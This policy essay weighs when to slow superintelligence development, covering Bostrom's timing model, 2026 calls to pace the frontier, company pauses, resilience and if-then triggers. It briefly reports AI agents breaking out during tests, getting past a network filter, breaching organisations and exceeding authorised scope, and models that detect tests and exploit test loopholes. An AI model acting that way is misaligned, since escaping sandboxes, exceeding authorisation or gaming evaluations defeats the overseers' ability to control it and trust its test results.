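Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the dangers of AI far more capable than people, now argues that long delays are usually a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

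Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

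He then allows safety research to lower the risk while people wait. This table shows the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

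Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom's assumptions imply that another year of delay is worthwhile if

yearly fall in AI risk > death rate before launch × chance of a successful launch − death rate after launch.

At a 20% risk, the fall has to be at least 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or 1.9 percentage points.

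The 2.5% seems too high for a short delay, because it assumes the same yearly chance of dying at every age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the risk has to fall by only about half a percentage point. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best delay in the 20% column rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people would grow older while they waited, but the correction considerably weakens his argument for haste.

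Bostrom favours a late pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he wants developers to reach that stage quickly and then stop for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His model assumes, though, that the catastrophe can happen only at launch. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, which suggests that studying a capable system before release can also be dangerous.

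### Whose interests count?

Most criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns the decision to count only people alive today. One critic argues that this choice settles the answer in advance, because almost any gamble is justified if only the present generation matters and only AI can save it from death. He points out that practically any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. Another participant cites Jan Kulveit's objection that Bostrom ignores what existing people want for their children and for humanity.

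Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this stance is correct and that his earlier work had examined the interests of future generations. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. A commenter who agreed with him cited a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly.

Governments may give future generations at least a little weight. If the priority is humanity's survival, a delay does far less harm. Deaths during the delay would be tragic but would not threaten the species, so the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) analysed this version of the problem. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.1% a year and the risk from AI were 20%, a one-year delay would have to lower the AI risk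 by only 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

Bostrom's answer also depends on medicine making little progress by itself. In one of his scenarios, the best pause at a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

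### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

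The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the ability to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that companies and governments must lay the groundwork in advance or they will be unable to coordinate when they need to.

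In January, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He went further in September, asking for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reports that Anthropic committed only to the first step.

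Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. After the July attack, he had told a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new AI capabilities. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, taking the view that each company can judge when to wait. ETV Bharat reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

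President Trump rejected slowing AI development, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Commercial interest could explain part of the companies' disagreement. A company near the front keeps its position if everyone slows down together, while one that is behind loses a chance to catch up.

### What the companies' own pauses show

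AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, as described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Company | What came before | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Training that prepared its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August |
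| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | External cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | A model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date |

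The Associated Press connects OpenAI's September pause with a different cause, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

These cases show that a company can quickly stop valuable work, including development as well as deployment. Each pause was a response to an incident involving the company's own systems, not to a forecast that AI would be very important or an agreement with a rival. The August pause was also too short to set OpenAI back much. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

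Companies may not all stop together. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because all the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by carrying on while the others wait.

Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it did so for this reason, in February 2026. Semafor reports that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. If every company followed that rule, none would pause in a close race. A company with a lead could pause until its rivals caught up. Bostrom considers this the least harmful kind of pause, but he thinks any current lead is a few months.

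Pauses by governments would be longer and could fail in more ways. A ban with an exemption for national security could push research into the military, and a country that signed a treaty could continue in secret. Computing power could also accumulate during a ban, so that AI advanced suddenly when the ban ended. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. The companies' pauses offer no evidence on whether that would work, because they didn't require outside inspectors to verify them or rival states to trust them.

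### What a delay has to achieve

Valuing a life at $10 million also lets us calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk of death to justify its cost. Suppose AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth for ten years, and a delay postpones the start by one year. The country would lose about $2.4 trillion over the decade, or $7,000 per person. The delay would be worth that cost if it lowered each person's risk of death by at least 0.07 percentage points. The table compares this with the other cases, using a 20% starting risk where the result depends on it.

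| What a year's delay postpones or risks | How far the risk of catastrophe must fall |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points of extra growth for ten years | 0.07 points |
| 7 points of extra growth for ten years | 0.9 points |
| Very long lives for people alive today | 0.5 points (1.9 with Bostrom's death rate) |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 0.08 points |

Cutting a 20% risk by half a percentage point is a small improvement, and a year of serious safety research might well achieve it. But someone who puts the starting risk below about 0.7% can't justify a year's delay under the third row's assumptions, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is therefore about the size of the danger and whether AI will cure ageing, and GDP forecasts are little help with either question.

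A delay also has to lower the total risk, not just one company's share of it. Suppose four companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 18.5%. If one pauses and halves its own risk, the total falls to 16.4%. If all four do, it falls to 9.6%. But if only one pauses and the other three hurry in response, raising their risks to 6% each, the total rises to 19%.

Delaying AI development by a year or two is therefore easiest to justify when rivals also stop and researchers have specific work to do in that time. A general slowdown today meets neither condition, but a pause near the end of development could meet both if it begins before the system can escape its tests. Companies and governments would have to agree on its terms well before then.

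## Which measures fit every case, and which should wait for a signal?

People who disagree about how large AI's effects will be can still agree on some measures. Tested backups make a hospital safer whether AI turns out to be a technology of the decade or something much larger. Licensing every company that trains an advanced model makes sense only in some cases, but a government can write the licensing law in advance and bring it into force if a specified event occurs.

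### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with the added difficulty that a developer may have replaced a model by the time a careful study of it is finished.

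Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence can be a way to delay regulation. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped protect industries from regulation. They conclude that regulation should first help people identify and study AI's risks, and discuss 15 goals for doing so. If no law requires companies to report accidents, for example, a low number of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety.

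Collecting evidence is usually cheap, but it doesn't help with a danger that arrives before the evidence does. The previous edition of Bengio's report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two ways companies and governments try to deal with this. Some rules require precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When nobody has evidence either way, a company can release its model under the first kind of rule but not under the second.

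### Sorting the measures

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, forums for international coordination and the ability to test AI systems are worth having whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Imposing strict safety requirements today means assuming that it will arrive soon, while taking a wait-and-see approach to jobs means assuming that it won't.

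They also match each kind of policy to a kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to changes in employment, wages and productivity. Support for AI research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts. This last rule is the least convincing, since a subsidy that speeds up AI development also leaves less time for the other policies.

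The same sorting works for AI's scale. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the times assume that a government starts without the necessary law.

| Measure | Pays off if AI is | Cost | Can a government reverse it? | Time to put in place | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | At any level | Low | Easily | 1–2 years | Now |
| Developer transparency | At any level | Low | Easily, except for secrets already published | 1–2 years | Now |
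| Better economic statistics | At any level | Low | Easily | 1 year for new questions, several for a useful trend | Now |
| Technical staff in government | At any level | Low | Easily | 1–3 years | Now |
| Cyber defences | At any level | Medium to high | Mostly, though not the money spent | Months for urgent repairs, years for power grids | Now |
| Biological defences | At any level | Medium | Mostly, though not the money spent | 1–3 years | Now |
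| Retraining | A technology of the century | Medium to high | Fairly easily | 2–4 years | Build the programmes now, expand them on a signal |
| Licensing of AI developers | Larger than that, or dangerous at any level | High, mostly for companies and users | With difficulty | 3 years or more | Draft now, apply on a signal |
| Large-scale redistribution | Larger than a technology of the century | Very high | With great difficulty | 3 years or more | Build the payment systems now, pay on a signal |

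The four cheapest measures mainly produce information, which is useful even if AI's effects are modest. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. A duty to report incidents would fill some of that gap, and might have revealed the faults in the sepsis tool long before outside researchers tested it.

Defences cost more, but criminals already attack hospitals and pandemics already happen, and these defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest paying security experts to look for weaknesses in schools, power grids and small government agencies as well as in technology companies' products. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous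 materials to protect against biological attacks.

Retraining is most useful in the middle of the scale. A technology of the decade displaces too few people to justify a large new programme. But if AI rapidly automated a broad range of mental work, Sarma and colleagues think retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might never appear. For example, retraining a laid-off accountant as a financial analyst wouldn't help if AI were doing analysts' work too.

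Redistribution would then matter more, but it is too expensive to start on a guess. American workers receive a little over half of what the economy produces, so replacing a tenth of their income would cost roughly $1.5 trillion a year. Narayanan and Kapoor support smaller steps, such as stronger safety nets and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Sarma and colleagues add that it takes years of legislative and administrative work to set up benefits that workers can take from job to job and to fund expanded unemployment insurance. A government can do that work before it knows how much it will need to pay.

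Licensing depends on danger more than on scale, because even a model that barely affected GDP might help someone make a weapon.

### Resilience

Most of the measures worth starting now build resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer preparing in advance to limit harm over rules meant to identify and prevent risks before deployment, because they think AI's risks are too hard to foresee at that stage. They also doubt that lawsuits after harm occurs are enough, since it is often unclear what caused it.

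Their proposals include supporting a free press, training officials, protecting whistleblowers, setting up early-warning systems and encouraging defenders to use AI. They call these policies "no regret" because the policies would help however AI develops. They also favour competition between AI developers, openly available models and a variety of regulators, but concede that these three measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say governments should pursue these three cautiously and be ready to change course.

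Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. In the early years of the internet, malicious programs spread between computers and caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their operating systems and testing software automatically, while governments didn't restrict access to computers. Some of the testing tools could find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could use them for free, including attackers. Defenders benefited more because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

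Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arrive at similar advice by following the steps that lead to harm. Someone develops an AI system, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use succeeds, and the damage grows from there. Most AI safety policy concerns development and spread. Bernardi and colleagues want more attention to the later steps, where society can do three things:

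- **Avoid** the harmful use. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that criminals have fewer people to send fraudulent emails to.
- **Defend** against it. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- **Remedy** the damage. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients after an attack on the electricity grid.

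The effects of these layers multiply, so together they can greatly reduce losses even if no single measure is very good. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, a tenth succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedies halve the cost of each success, the total falls to $12.5 million.

Bernardi and colleagues think restrictions on AI models will become less practical as the models get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had each trained at least one model using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule that applied to every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover small firms and perhaps individuals.

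Both pairs of arguments therefore support incident reporting, public education about AI, international cooperation and the use of AI by defenders. They differ on restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues see resilience as a supplement to controls on AI models, and want companies to release new models in stages so that others have time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands make society less resilient. If thousands of products rely on one company's model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when most offices ran Microsoft Windows.

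### Where resilience runs out

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but not of risk. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such controls worked for nuclear weapons, at great cost, because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

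But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. A software company can repair a known flaw in that time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. Restrictions can therefore complement resilience by giving defenders time to prepare that they might not otherwise have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats cyber defence in the months after Anthropic's Mythos model as crucial preparation for the AI-assisted attacks that later models will make possible.

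Resilience helps much less against harm that nobody can recover from. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks could do permanent damage if they go unchecked even briefly. For a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, they propose that government agencies remove harmful systems from positions of power, much as competition authorities break up monopolies. That would work only while the agencies still had more power than the systems.

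Resilience also requires many organisations to act competently at the same time, which Kapoor and Narayanan think is why governments have neglected it. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities have to change what they do. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much simpler. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with advanced AI, which would at least show where its defences are weakest.

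Someone can reject the idea that AI is a normal technology and still want more resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason to theirs. AI not being normal would make it especially important that defences don't slow down while attackers speed up.

### If-then commitments

Measures that would be wasteful today need a rule for when to start. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains one approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator commits that if an AI model has a certain ability, certain precautions must be in place, and that work on the model will wait until they are. His main example has the four parts that any trigger needs:

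- **An indicator.** Testers measure how well a model could guide a person without specialist knowledge through making a chemical or biological weapon. They can't run the real experiment, so they use harmless substitutes or easier tasks. A model that fails at something easier is probably not close to the dangerous ability.
- **A threshold.** Karnofsky suggests that the person would need a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.
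- **A prepared response.** The developer may release the model only if determined users can't get such help from it, and must protect the model's files from theft by terrorists. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it.
- **Someone who decides.** So far this has mostly been the developer. Karnofsky's follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that most attempts to define such thresholds came from AI companies. He wants outside auditors to check the results and, in time, regulators to enforce the rules.

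This arrangement suits people who disagree about AI's future. Those who expect the dangerous ability next year also expect the precautions then, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay only for the tests.

Economic measures can have triggers as well. The United States pays extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states where unemployment passes a set level. The law sets the threshold and the payment, and the indicator is an official statistic, so no politician has to decide that a crisis has begun. A government worried about AI could write similar rules for retraining funds or wage insurance, perhaps using employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

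Triggers suit sudden dangers better than gradual ones. Karnofsky says that harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that governments may do better to notice and react to them. For example, nobody could easily have named in advance the point at which social media became bad for teenagers.

### Late, gamed and abandoned triggers

A trigger is useless if the indicator moves too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Developers can also improve a model after testing it. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest the ability is near, rather than waiting until it is clearly present. A larger buffer gives better protection but causes more false alarms.

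Companies can also influence the indicator. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a public ranking, where it wanted a high score. With a safety trigger, a company has reason to want a low score, and careless testing may produce one and let it avoid expensive precautions. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled testers to get the best possible performance out of the model, and outsiders to check their work. Using several indicators would give companies less reason to game any one of them.

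The most damaging objection is that companies abandon their commitments when these become costly. Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards lasted until February 2026. Karnofsky had suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to overtake the company. Much of what Anthropic later adopted fits that description. He also wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop a race for large profits.

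OpenAI's experience is more mixed. Its 2024 rules allowed further development only of models that rated "high" or below after safeguards. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "critical", the next level up, in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the "critical" rating, and two days later it began releasing the model. Axios reports that OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The trigger produced a response, but OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the process and decided what followed. The response was milder than the 2024 rules might have led people to expect, though the comparison isn't exact because those rules concerned the risk that remained after safeguards.

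*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint. It argues that AI has already met or nearly met the triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people, and concludes that companies should pause. Hindsight makes that argument too easy, because people in 2020 might have chosen thresholds that later looked trivial. Still, triggers provide no protection if people reinterpret every threshold once AI reaches it.

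Sarma and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They infer that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances, so they advise against automatic tripwires. They do want triggers for *reassessment*, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These would require officials to review their plans but not to adopt any particular measure.

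That advice is sensible for licensing, which is hard to undo, but too cautious for measures that are easy to reverse. A false alarm that leads a developer to guard its files more closely for three months does little harm. A rule could therefore make such precautions automatic and require a review, with a deadline and a published decision, before anything more drastic.

### How early must a trigger fire?

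The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* uses the Act to illustrate that laws take years while the technology changes in months. A capability that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon, would double almost ten times in 39 months, increasing about 860-fold.

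The same arithmetic gives the latest point at which a trigger can fire. The lead time includes everything between the observation and the moment the measure takes effect: confirming the result, deciding, passing any law and enforcing it. During that time, the capability keeps growing, so

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a working month. The table shows the task length at which the trigger must fire.

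| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (law already passed) | 80 hours | 95 hours | 113 hours |
| 1 year | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 years | 38 minutes | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 39 months (as for the AI Act) | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1.8 hours |

At a four-month doubling time, a government that needed 39 months to prepare for AI that can do month-long tasks would have to act when AI could do 11-minute tasks. AI passed that point between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, when few legislators would have accepted it as a sign that month-long tasks were close. If the legislature has already passed the law and officials need only three months to apply it, they can wait until AI can do 95-hour tasks, when the evidence would be far stronger. Preparing a measure in advance therefore reduces the risk of both acting too late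 and acting on a false alarm.

Measurement errors also cause delay. If tests detect only half of a model's actual capability, the trigger fires one doubling late, which here means four months. An official unsure whether the doubling time is three months or six should plan for three if acting late would be much worse than a false alarm.

The best models could already complete tasks of at least 16 hours in early 2026. Under these assumptions, a measure that takes a year to put in place would have had to start within a couple of months of that result. METR's current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so officials couldn't use them to tell when AI had reached 20 hours or 95. Governments that want to rely on such a trigger would first have to pay for harder tests.

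Task length is only a proxy for danger, which may depend on particular skills. OpenAI first rated a model "high" for cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one "critical" in September. Lawmakers who waited for the first "high" rating before drafting a law on "critical" models would have had seven months to draft and pass it.

### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act has both slow and fast parts. Its duties for "high-risk" systems apply to listed uses such as hiring and lending, which assumes that legislators can identify the important uses years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor object that risk varies more within such fields than between them. An insurer, for example, might use AI to reject claims or only to read scanned forms. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.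 The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the original proposal, or almost 20 doublings at the recent pace.

The postponement also shows that the EU can move faster. The Centre for Future Generations expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but the changes the Commission proposed in November 2025 entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026. They also tightened the law by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. But eight months is still two doublings, and delaying a duty is usually easier than agreeing on a new one.

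The Act also has its own trigger, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and imposes extra duties on that developer. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The trigger's weakness is its reliance on the number of training calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, so a model can become more dangerous without coming much closer to the threshold.

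American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, addressed the evidence dilemma. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026.

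These state laws are useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly, because reports of accidents help in both cases. Companies can tighten their precautions as fast as they revise their own plans, but they can also choose weak precautions. Neither law would by itself help a worker who lost a job to AI or a hospital that couldn't afford better security.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence can be changed faster than the other arrangements. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The signatories could strengthen it within weeks if a test result alarmed them, without waiting for a legislature. They could abandon it just as quickly, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce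 it. An auditor could still make it harder for a company to ignore a trigger without anyone noticing, if the auditor sees the test results and can publish what they show.
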